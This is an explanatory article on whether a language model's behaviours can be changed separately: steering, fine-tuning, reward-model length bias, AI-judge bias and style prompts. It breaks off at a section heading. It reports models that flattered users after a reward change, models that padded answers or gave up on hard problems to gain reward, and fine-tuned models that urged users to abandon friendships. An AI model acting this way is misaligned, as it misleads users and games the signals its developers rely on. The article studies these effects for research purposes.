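# Whether One Behaviour of a Language Model Can Be Changed Without Changing Others

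## What it means to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. Companies keep adjusting their models after release. When users complain that the answers are too long or too stiff, or that the model refuses to answer harmless questions, developers try to fix that one problem and usually want everything else to stay the same.

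In August 2025, after users found its new model, GPT-5, too formal, OpenAI acted on something close to the request "make the model friendlier and change nothing else". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes the company's announcement, which said that GPT-5 would offer small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy.

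A developer can check whether an update made a model friendlier by scoring friendliness before and after. Checking that nothing else changed would mean testing every other behaviour, including how often the model corrects a user's mistake, how long its answers are, which requests it refuses and whether its code runs. Nobody has a complete list of these behaviours, and OpenAI's announcement covered one of them. It can also be hard to guess which behaviour will change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew an update to o4-mini, one of its smaller models, in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI does not explain in the notes how the two were related.

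A behaviour is a measurable pattern in a model's output, such as refusing, hedging or writing at length. An intervention is any change made to alter a behaviour, and the intended behaviour is the one it is meant to alter. A side effect is a change in any other behaviour, whether welcome or not. If an intervention meant to make a model friendlier also made it more accurate, the gain in accuracy would be a side effect.

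### Four ways to intervene

Developers build a model in two phases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, as training a network to predict what comes next, given the beginning of a book, a news article or a forum thread. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until it predicts well. The second phase, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant.

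Prompting changes only the model's input. The developer writes a standing instruction, called the system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI used this method in January 2026 to make its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational. A prompt can ask for "slightly" or "intensely" friendly answers, but it has no numerical setting for intensity. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) found that prompting was consistently effective at inducing emotions and personality traits in four models, but weak at setting their intensity.

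Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a thousand friendly replies, and changes the weights to make such replies more likely. Because the same weights produce everything else the model writes, changing them can also affect other behaviour. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of old skills and unintended drift in behaviour among the known drawbacks of fine-tuning a whole network.

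Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses scores instead of examples. Developers collect preferences between answers, from people or from another AI, and train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers based on those preferences. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to write down what a good answer looks like, but training reinforces whatever scores well, including habits that no one intended.

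Steering works while the model runs. At each layer, the network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which, researchers think, some feature or behaviour varies. To find one for friendliness, a researcher averages the activations over friendly replies, averages them over unfriendly ones, and subtracts. Steering adds the result back during generation:

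h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the model's activations at one layer, v for the direction and α for the strength. A negative α makes the model less friendly, and α = 0 leaves it unchanged.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two of Google's small Gemma models. Any steering method that achieved more of the intended effect than a purpose-written prompt also caused larger side effects overall. This is discouraging because steering is local and reversible, and so looks well suited to changing one behaviour. The methods were tested on getting the model to express particular concepts in its answers, so the ranking may not carry over to traits such as warmth.

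### Separability as a matter of degree

Two behaviours are separable when one can change, over a stated range and set of contexts, while the other stays within a stated margin. Write s(α, c) for the average score of the behaviour that should stay put, when an intervention runs at strength α in context c. The behaviour is separable from the intended one if

|s(α, c) − s(0, c)| ≤ m

for every strength in the range and every context in the set, where m is the tolerated margin and the range is wide enough to give the intended change. If the condition fails, the two behaviours are entangled under that intervention. Another intervention might still pull them apart.

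Whether a change meets the definition can depend on the margin allowed for side effects, the strength of the intervention and the contexts tested. When *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model towards nervousness, carelessness also rose, by 18% of the main effect. The paper counts this as well-targeted steering, but a developer who tolerates side effects of only a tenth of the main effect would call it a failure. Yang and colleagues found that intended effects and side effects generally grow together as the intervention gets stronger, so a pair of behaviours can pass at low strength and fail at high strength. When the same team switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the intended effect often survived but the side effects tended to get worse, with answers straying from the instruction and reading less fluently. For this reason, the evaluation protocol in *Sparse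 Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) separately measures how the model responds to different strengths, whether other behaviours are preserved and whether the intervention can be reused on unseen prompts.

The table below illustrates the idea with invented figures. Each row is an intervention, each column is a behaviour, and each cell shows the change in that behaviour's score on a 100-point scale.

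| Intervention | Friendliness | Brevity | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it friendlier | +20 | −6 | −1 |
| Make it briefer | −9 | +25 | 0 |
| Make it refuse less | +2 | 0 | −15 |

The diagonal of the table shows the intended effects, and every other cell would be zero if the behaviours were perfectly separable. Suppose the developer tolerates unintended changes of up to 3 points. Refusals stay within that margin in every row that targets another behaviour, but changing either friendliness or brevity moves the other by more than 3 points. If effects grow in proportion to strength, applying "make it friendlier" at half strength gives +10 on friendliness and −3 on brevity, which is just within the margin. This helps only if 10 points of friendliness are enough.

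The cells for friendliness and brevity also differ (−6 one way, −9 the other), and real tables show the same asymmetry. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered a model on warmth and sycophancy. Steering against sycophancy lowered it from 85.0 to 46.0, but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth raised warmth to 66.0 and left sycophancy almost unchanged at 84.5. Sycophancy changed so little partly because it was already near its ceiling and because the warmth setting raised warmth by less than five points.

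A single number can summarise the unintended changes in a row, but it depends on which behaviours are measured. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) squares the unintended changes, averages them and takes the square root. For "make it friendlier" this gives √((6² + 1²)/2), or about 4.3. Adding ten behaviours that do not change lowers the figure to about 1.8, although the loss of brevity is the same. In the paper's tests on three models, reasoning stayed largely stable whichever behaviour was steered, while social behaviours such as sycophancy were among the most disturbed. A test suite made up mostly of reasoning problems would therefore make many interventions appear to have few side effects.

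Measuring more behaviours helps show whether changing one has left the others alone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures 67, but even these are only a sample of everything else the model does. Deciding when a small measured change counts as no change also requires its own statistical test.

### Five sources of entanglement

Suppose the friendlier model also flatters its users more. This could have at least five causes, and a fix for one may have no effect on another.

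The two behaviours may overlap in meaning. A very short answer cannot be exhaustive, whatever the model and whatever the training, and no engineering will change that. The developer has to pick one or ask for something narrower, such as brief answers that always keep the safety warning. Warmth and flattery overlap more loosely. Ogasawara and colleagues give the example of someone who feels low and wants to eat ice cream: a warm reply can be understanding and still raise the drawbacks. But approval is part of what readers take for warmth, and the authors suspect that some of the warmth they lost was intrinsically tied to sycophancy. Meaning is probably not the main story in general. Ong and colleagues tried to predict side effects from the similarity between the written definitions of behaviours and got correlations of only 0.07 to 0.10. (Similarity of wording is a crude stand-in for overlap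 in meaning, since the definitions of two incompatible behaviours may share many words or none.)

Two behaviours may also change together because they occur together in human text. Marks and colleagues argue that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, including in its other habits. If the agreeable people in novels and forums also tend to avoid contradicting others, training for friendliness could make the assistant less willing to contradict users.

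Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested this kind of link by creating one. They wrote a thousand documents about a fictitious character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships, and trained models on them mixed with ordinary web text. Neither behaviour appeared at that stage. They then fine-tuned the models on the duck style alone, and the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three invented characters and two models, the behaviour left out of fine-tuning rose from 0% to between 23% and 93% of answers to questions that probed for it. The same fine-tuning without the documents produced none of it. Fine-tuning on a similar style or interest instead produced it in at most 10% of answers in the model they tested, so further training alone probably doesn't explain the effect. A system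 prompt asking for the duck style was enough to make the model discourage friendships in 45% of answers.

The documents stated the association far more bluntly than ordinary text would, and the paper leaves open whether realistic pretraining has the same effect. If it does, the remedy is to change the documents or to train away the unwanted associated behaviour beforehand. Hahm and colleagues trained it away beforehand and reduced it to 0%, but they knew which behaviour to look for.

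Reward can also link two behaviours. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so the signal rewarded agreement as well as usefulness. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and none of the tests before release tracked sycophancy specifically. If that assessment is right, the remedy is to change which answers earn a high reward.

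A fourth possibility is that the behaviours share machinery inside the network. For steering, the simplest case is geometric. If v is the direction for warmth and u, a vector of length one, is the direction for sycophancy, then adding αv also moves the activations by α(v·u) along u. The two directions interfere unless they are at right angles, and a network that stores more features than it has dimensions (known as superposition) cannot keep all of them at right angles. The obvious remedy is to separate the directions before steering. Ogasawara and colleagues did this while trying to raise warmth and lower sycophancy together. The unsteered model scored 61.5 on warmth. Steering reduced that to 30 with the ordinary method and to 42 or 43 with separated directions, so the correction recovered 12 or 13 of the 31.5 points lost. Sycophancy was 51.5 with both methods.

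Other attempts have gone less well. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) forced a set of personality directions to right angles and found that steering became substantially weaker, perhaps because the traits rely on shared meanings that coherent text needs. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that directions that were already almost perpendicular (the closest pair had a cosine of 0.086, where 0 means a right angle) still changed each other's behaviours, so right angles among activations don't guarantee independence in what the model writes.

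Hahm and colleagues also steered their models towards the trained behaviours, after removing from each steering direction the part that pointed towards the accompanying unwanted behaviour. The unwanted behaviours still appeared, in up to 60% to 80% of answers depending on the character. In Ducky's case, a developer who wrongly blamed overlapping directions would have applied the standard geometric fix and still had a model that talks people out of their friendships.

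The remaining possible explanation is the measurement itself. Researchers often have another language model score the answers, and this judge may confuse qualities they want to measure separately. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI judges often conflate fluency with relevance. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied twelve AI judges marking school essays and found that when a judge gives several sub-scores at once, a shared impression influences all of them. Asking for each sub-score separately halved the effect. Human examiners show this effect too, and it is unsettled whether AI judges are worse.

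A judge of this kind could report a side effect in a model whose accuracy had not changed, or miss a real one because the friendlier wording offset the points lost for errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge's verdict to stay the same when an edit leaves the measured quality unchanged, and to change when a minimal edit alters that quality. For the friendliness request, a developer can add a greeting to a correct answer, which should not affect the accuracy score, and then change one date in it, which should lower the score. This takes no retraining, so it makes sense to try it before the other repairs.

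## Answer length and answer quality in preference training

Length and quality are a convenient first case because length can be measured with a word count, without an AI judge. When developers started training models on preferences, the models wrote longer answers and won more comparisons, and it was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better content.

### How length enters the score

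A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) summed over all the pairs.

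The formula has no term for quality, so any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, such as greater length, helps the model fit the data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used preference data from the AI company Anthropic, and the chosen answer was longer in 58% of its test pairs. A reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would fit such pairs best by scoring the longer one higher by ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Real reward models process the whole text, but they can also learn to favour longer answers.

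Suppose a reward model has learned this rule (the numbers are invented):

r = quality + 0.005 × words

A 300-word answer of quality 1 scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and a 600-word answer of quality 0 scores 0 + 3 = 3.0. The worse answer scores 0.5 higher, so the model predicts that it will be preferred with probability sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62. Without the length term, the better answer scores 1 higher and would be preferred with probability sigmoid(1) = 0.73.

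The error matters more once a language model is trained to maximise these scores. At 0.005 per word, 200 words of padding raise the score as much as one unit of quality, and padding is much easier to produce. Training for quality therefore also makes answers longer, much as training on thumbs-up clicks seems to have made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

### How much of the improvement was length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried a reward that depended only on answer length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this reward reproduced most of the improvement that preference training had brought over fine-tuning on example answers.

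The benchmarks had a similar weakness. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and reports the percentage of wins. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so in 2024 Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version, which estimates the win rate after removing the effect of length. Agreement with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. People also tend to favour longer answers, so this agreement doesn't prove that the corrected score measures only quality.

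AI judges still differ in how they treat padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on answers padded with filler and on answers cut short. Three judges favoured the padded versions, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44 (zero means no preference), yet they also picked the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. A Claude model slightly penalised the filler, with a score of −0.12, and picked the complete answer 96% of the time.

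Reward models can rely heavily on an answer's surface features. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained six reward models and then replaced the question in each test pair with the words "empty prompt" or with an unrelated question. Accuracy hardly changed. One model scored the human-preferred answer higher 62.8% of the time with the right question, 65.2% with no question and 60.9% with the wrong one. In over 85% of cases, the models ranked the two answers the same way whatever the question was. Length need not explain all of this, since a fluent answer might look better than a clumsy one even without its question, but the scores also rose almost linearly with length.

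About 60% of the preferred answers in that test set were the longer ones, so a model could get that score by always picking the longer answer. Cai and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, once with the better answer shorter and once with it longer. On the rewritten pairs, the ordinary reward models scored between 54% and 61%, not far above guessing.

### Three recent remedies

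Most early corrections assumed a linear relation between length and reward. One subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each word. Another, a 2024 method called ODIN, gives the reward model two outputs, one meant to capture length and the other quality. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the scores of reward models that have already been trained. It estimates the typical reward for answers of about the same length and subtracts it. This raised the average score of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, by 3.11 points.

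#### Rewriting answers to vary one thing at a time

It is hard to tell from observed pairs whether an answer was preferred for its length or its content, because longer answers usually contain different content. To separate the two, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers either to change the length but keep the meaning, or to make the content worse but keep the length. A separate classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

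If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A is rewritten at B's length, the original preference probably came from length. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as biased when more than half of the rewrites reversed the ranking, and 47% of pairs qualified. They had selected pairs in which the longer answer won, so this figure is not an estimate for preference data as a whole. They then retrained the reward model on the reversed pairs, with B marked as better, and on pairs of equal length that differed only in content.

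On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, retraining raised the reward model's accuracy from 25% to 49%, about what guessing would give. On the first version of RewardBench, where guessing also gives 50%, the retrained model averaged 50.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. A reward model whose scores no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones would produce much the same figures, although Kim and colleagues describe the result as removing length bias without compromising general performance.

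Yet the language model trained with it did improve. Its length-controlled win rate against Llama 2, an older Meta model, was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the one trained with the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter. Perhaps the new reward model is better at telling apart that language model's own answers than the benchmark's. Either way, the reward model's benchmark accuracy is poor evidence that the method maintained quality, and the evidence for the method comes from the language model's answers.

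#### Fitting the shape of the bias

Zhao and colleagues questioned the straight line. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small second network then learns to predict that model's scores from length alone, which reveals the shape of the relation. In the third stage the reward model trains again, with a penalty for agreeing with the length-based prediction:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |ρ(r, r̂)|

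Here r̂ is the score predicted from length and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The first term keeps the model fitting the preferences, and the second pushes the correlation towards zero. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so the small one can follow the bias as it changes.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per word can't match that shape. If answers stop earning extra reward after 100 tokens, a penalty that keeps growing deducts reward that the extra length never added.

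The effect on accuracy depended on whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. For the reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where they had preferred the longer answer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%, but this measure favours models biased towards long answers, because people preferred the longer answer in most pairs. The average of the two groups' accuracies rose from 68.8% to 69.7%. With Google's Gemma2-9B, this average rose more, from 64.2% to 67.7%.

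#### Holding the answer fixed and changing the request

Cai and colleagues wanted the reward model to keep its sensitivity to length but use it only when the user had asked for a particular length. Ordinary reward models can't do this. In their tests, when two answers were both adequate but only one obeyed a length limit, these models picked the right answer about half the time.

Training directly on length instructions taught compliance quickly, but accuracy on quality fell below that of ordinary reward models. So Cai and colleagues turned the comparison round: the answer stays the same and the request changes. Suppose the chosen answer to a question has 200 words. The model learns that this answer suits the plain question better than the question plus "in 100 words or less". Now suppose the rejected answer has 150 words. The model learns that it suits the question plus "in 200 words or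 less" better than the plain question. The formula is still Bradley–Terry's, with the roles swapped:

P(x preferred to x′ | y) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x′, y))

where y is the answer, x the plain question and x′ the question with a limit that y breaks. Because both sides contain the same answer, neither its length nor its quality can explain the preference, and the model has to compare the length with the request. Training mixes these examples with the ordinary pairs.

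On the rewritten test pairs, the new reward models chose the better answer 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 54% to 61% for ordinary ones and 56% to 68% for ODIN. When trained on only one of the two kinds of example, the models' accuracy on quality fell to about the ordinary level or below. They also did worse than chance at judging length limits, apparently because they had learned to raise or lower the score whenever there was a length instruction, regardless of the answer.

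The table compares language models trained with and without each correction. The win rates are the plain ones, without length control.

| Correction | Change in answer length | Win rate without it | Win rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten answers (Kim and colleagues) | −45% | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| Fitted curve (Zhao and colleagues) | −30% | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| Fixed answer, changed request (Cai and colleagues) | −54% | 40.3% | 49.3% |

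Only the direction can be compared across rows, because each team used different models and opponents. Zhao et al. and Cai et al. measured wins against the model that training started from, so the last row means that the model with corrected training won about as often as it lost to that starting model.

### When a longer answer is better

Bu and colleagues argued in 2025 that corrections for length bias often go too far and hurt performance. Length is sometimes part of quality. If someone asks for a detailed revision plan, a one-sentence answer is worse because it is short. The method Bu and colleagues proposed adjusts the reward according to the prompt.

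There is evidence that the apparent preference for longer answers is partly a preference for information. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split AI judges' preferences into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains, and found that length affects the judges' preferences through the second part. A developer would want to remove the reward for filler and keep the reward for information, but a correction based only on word count can't separate the two.

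The newer methods only partly answer the objection. Zhao and colleagues push the correlation between score and length towards zero regardless of the question, though they concede that the true correlation in human preferences may not be zero. Their method lost seven points of accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won. They argue that this happened because the model stopped using length as a shortcut, since ranking by length alone would score 100% on those pairs. That surely explains some of the loss, but some of the longer answers may have won because they were thorough, and the accuracy figures don't show how much of the loss came from each cause.

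Kim and colleagues answer the objection better in principle, because their rewrites are supposed to keep the information constant, so a longer answer that contains more information should keep its advantage. But their reward model's accuracy was near chance, so it is hard to say that such answers did keep it.

Cai and colleagues' method comes closest, since it keeps length as a criterion when the user states a limit. But most people who need a long answer, such as someone asking how to appeal a tax decision, don't give a word count, and the method has no special provision for needs that the question only implies.

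The usual tests are also poor ways to settle this. A length-controlled win rate removes the effect of length whether or not the extra words were useful, and the rewritten pairs of Cai and colleagues are designed to make length uninformative. A reward model that wrongly ignored length would score only slightly worse on either test. The plain win rates in the table are better evidence. AI judges generally favour longer answers, so shorter answers that win more often have probably not lost much that the judges value.

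ODIN's results suggest that overcorrection depends on the setting. ODIN raised length-controlled win rates in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on their own small model, answers became half as long and the length-controlled win rate fell to 12.2%, below the 17.0% of a model with no preference training.

### Testing for overcorrection with arithmetic

School arithmetic gives a cleaner test, because a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses three solutions to each problem: a short correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

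All five reward models they tested failed, in different directions. An older one did no better than chance at picking the correct solution when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, penalised padded solutions, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Bu and colleagues' complaint therefore still holds for some of the strongest open reward models of 2026.

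Fein and colleagues corrected the bias inside the network. They found a direction for verbosity, p, by the same subtraction of averages that steering uses, with padded and short correct solutions as the two groups. After scaling p to length one, they removed the part of the activations, h, that lay along it before the model computed its score:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

This can correct a bias for or against long answers, because it removes the information about verbosity instead of adding a penalty. It narrowed the gaps in both directions. Average accuracy on the second version of RewardBench fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had set a margin of 5 points, so they count this as no meaningful loss. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new arithmetic problems. The average correlation between length and score among solutions to the same problem fell from 0.076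 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. On arithmetic, at least, a reward model can lose its sensitivity to length without becoming less accurate.

The same method failed for sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues tried to stop the reward models from favouring agreement with a user's wrong answer, the models also gave lower scores to agreement with a right one, or something else got worse. Length may be one of the easier cases, because padding a correct solution doesn't make it wrong, whereas an accurate answer sometimes has to agree with the user.

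*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixes aimed at a single bias redirect the pressure of training towards other biases. One of these could be a bias against expressing doubt. Fein and colleagues found that correct answers were ranked below wrong answers much more often when they began with an expression of doubt, with accuracy down by 22.6% on average. A language model that can no longer gain reward by padding its answers might still gain it by sounding certain, and a developer who checked only length and average quality could miss that change.

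### Length penalties in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and every token costs time and money. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result, so training doesn't need a learned reward model with a hidden bonus for length. Developers who want shorter workings can subtract an explicit charge:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise) − λ × tokens

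The effect on accuracy depends on λ and on the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model solves a hard problem 80% of the time with 3,000 tokens of working and 60% of the time with 1,000. At λ = 0.00005, the average reward is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 for the long approach and 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 for the short one, so training favours the long one. At λ = 0.0002, the average rewards are 0.20 and 0.40, so training favours the short one, which is 20 percentage points less accurate. The switch happens at λ = 0.20/2,000 = 0.0001, where the penalty for the extra 2,000 tokens equals the gain in accuracy.

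On an easy problem where both approaches are right 95% of the time, any positive length penalty favours the shorter one without reducing accuracy. On the hard problem, with only these two approaches available, the penalty either fails to shorten the working or makes the model less accurate. An average over both kinds of problem could show a large reduction in length and a small loss of accuracy, without showing that the whole loss came from the hard problems.

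Penalizing the length of wrong answers can also teach a model to give up. If it almost never solves a certain kind of problem, its highest-reward response is the shortest wrong answer, and it will learn to give that. *Shorten After You're Right*, a 2026 paper on length penalties by Danlong Yuan and colleagues, is named for the alternative, which is to penalize length only in correct answers. This removes the reward for giving up quickly, but it barely changes the trade-off on the hard problem above, where the switch to the shorter, less accurate approach moves from λ = 0.0001 to about 0.00011.

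## Prompts that ask for one style and change several

Developers can also shorten answers through the system prompt, which requires no training but can still make the work worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added length limits to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, because a new model wrote too much. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the limits were 25 words between actions and 100 words for a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. While investigating complaints about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One of the tests showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the limits four days after releasing them.

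Asking for brevity sometimes makes models more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave seven models 115 benchmark questions with and without a word limit, and the limit raised the accuracy of the four larger models by 26 percentage points. But Hakim chose these questions from a set of 1,485 because small models did better on them than large ones, so the large models had a lot of room to improve. Other changes to the prompt might have helped them too.

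Style prompts can also change how an answer comes across, such as how expert or friendly it seems. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this for twelve common style words in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*.

### Twelve style words against a neutral prompt

The words come from 127 papers on chatbots, published between 2023 and mid-2025. The papers described 342 chatbots, 52% of which had only one style word in their prompt. Cho and colleagues kept the words that appeared at least five times and merged near-synonyms such as "short" and "concise". This left concise, efficient, detailed, expert, helpful, impartial, polite, friendly, empathetic, engaging, outgoing and curious.

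Each styled prompt named a topic and added a sentence such as "Please be concise in your response." The neutral prompt named only the topic. Three models (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B) replied to 200 opening messages, half of them requests for help and half everyday conversation. Each message had five replies for each of 12 style words and one neutral reply, which makes 61 replies per message and 12,200 for all 200 messages. The paper gives 12,200 as the size of the whole dataset, but by this count it covers only one of the three models.

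Qwen3-8B also acted as the judge. It compared a styled reply with a neutral reply to the same message and had to pick the one that showed more of a given quality, such as expertise or helpfulness. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the styled reply won, so 50% means the style word made no difference on average. Win rates measure how often a quality fell but not by how much, so a word that made every reply very slightly less expert would score 0% for expertise.

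When the prompt asked for "concise" replies, the replies won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Asking for "efficient" replies shortened them about as often, but they won more comparisons, with 33.8% on helpfulness and either 37.8% or 34.6% on expertise (the paper gives both figures).

Some pairs of styles affected each other in opposite ways. Asking for expertise raised efficiency to 66.0%, but asking for efficiency lowered expertise. Asking for empathy raised impartiality to 57.6%, but asking for impartiality lowered empathy to 40.1%.

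These figures are averages over the three models, which differed a good deal. GPT-5-mini showed only weak effects on requests for help, while Qwen3-8B showed strong ones in both kinds of conversation. Cho and colleagues didn't test the largest models, so the averages may not apply to those models.

### Asking for both qualities

If "concise" makes a model seem less expert, a developer might ask it to be concise and expert. Cho and colleagues tried this with five pairs of words. They also tried keeping the one-word prompt and steering the model towards the missing quality. Each cell below gives the win rate for the first quality, then the second.

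| Pair | First word only | Second word only | Both words | First word plus steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | 81.2% / 28.1% | 47.9% / 70.9% | 48.2% / 70.9% | 36.7% / 66.0% |
| Efficient, helpful | 53.2% / 29.1% | 58.7% / 59.9% | 39.4% / 94.5% | 31.5% / 94.1% |
| Curious, empathetic | 82.2% / 43.8% | 73.0% / 83.8% | 93.4% / 87.8% | 94.0% / 82.0% |
| Engaging, impartial | 98.2% / 30.4% | 24.8% / 78.8% | 99.0% / 48.4% | 94.8% / 47.4% |
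| Polite, efficient | 69.7% / 44.0% | 22.1% / 52.2% | 98.3% / 64.1% | 95.9% / 45.9% |

Adding "expert" to the "concise" prompt raised expertise from 28.1% to 70.9% but cut concision from 81.2% to 48.2%. These results are almost the same as for "expert" alone, so "concise" had almost no effect in the combined prompt. A reply only had to be shorter and more expert than the neutral one to win on both counts, which may be possible even if an expert answer needs a minimum length, as Cho and colleagues suggest. The experiment shows only that this prompt didn't reliably produce such replies.

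"Curious and empathetic" worked much better, with both qualities scoring higher than under either word alone. One sentence can often show both curiosity and concern, as in "How did she take the news?" Models tend to show expertise by adding detail and caveats, which lengthens the answer. Two qualities probably conflict when they change the same property of the text, here its length, in opposite directions.

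It is hard to predict from the effects of single words which pairs will conflict, so a developer has to test the combined prompt. "Efficient" alone made replies much less polite and "polite" alone made them less efficient, yet the two words together raised both qualities above the neutral level. "Helpful" alone raised both helpfulness and efficiency, but adding it to "efficient" lowered efficiency to 39.4%. A developer using that pair would do better to delete "efficient", since "helpful" alone gave a higher efficiency score than "efficient" did. Changing the order of the words didn't remove the side effects.

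Steering was usually no better than using both words, and it reduced concision further, to 36.7%. This may be partly because Cho and colleagues chose the layer at which steering most increased the missing quality, without checking its effect on the quality named in the prompt.

### Length and the judge's scores

The judge is a small language model, and Cho and colleagues don't report checking its choices against people's. Its instructions didn't define "expert". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI judges favour longer answers more than people do. The judge may therefore have treated length as a sign of expertise, much as reward models can treat it as a sign of quality.

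The ban on ties makes this worse. For example, the concise reply might always be shorter, and the two replies might be equally expert in half the comparisons. If the judge picks the longer reply in all of those, and the other comparisons split evenly, the concise reply wins 25% overall. That is very close to the reported 25.6%, even though concise replies in this example are no less expert on average.

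The difference between "concise" and "efficient" is some evidence against this explanation. Both words shortened replies about equally often, so a judge that considered only length should have given them similar expertise scores. But concise replies may have been much shorter than efficient ones, since a win rate on length doesn't measure how much shorter the replies were.

Llama's replies to the "efficient" prompt won only 53.2% of comparisons on efficiency, while replies to "expert" prompts, which were usually longer than neutral ones, won 66.0% across the three models. Cho and colleagues suggest that the expert replies contained more information. The judge may also have been rating something closer to overall quality than efficiency.

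Using human judges wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Sunkavalli compared AI judges with pairs of human raters on two sets of school essays, and no AI judge let a general impression affect its separate scores more than the more susceptible human in the pair did. If users also take length as a sign of expertise, a concise chatbot will seem less expert to them, even if its answers are just as accurate. This counts as a side effect if the developer cares about users' impressions, but not if the developer cares only about accuracy. Padding the concise replies with filler, as *Judging the Judges* did when testing for length bias, would help show how much of the expertise score is due to length.

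### Treating a request as a point in space

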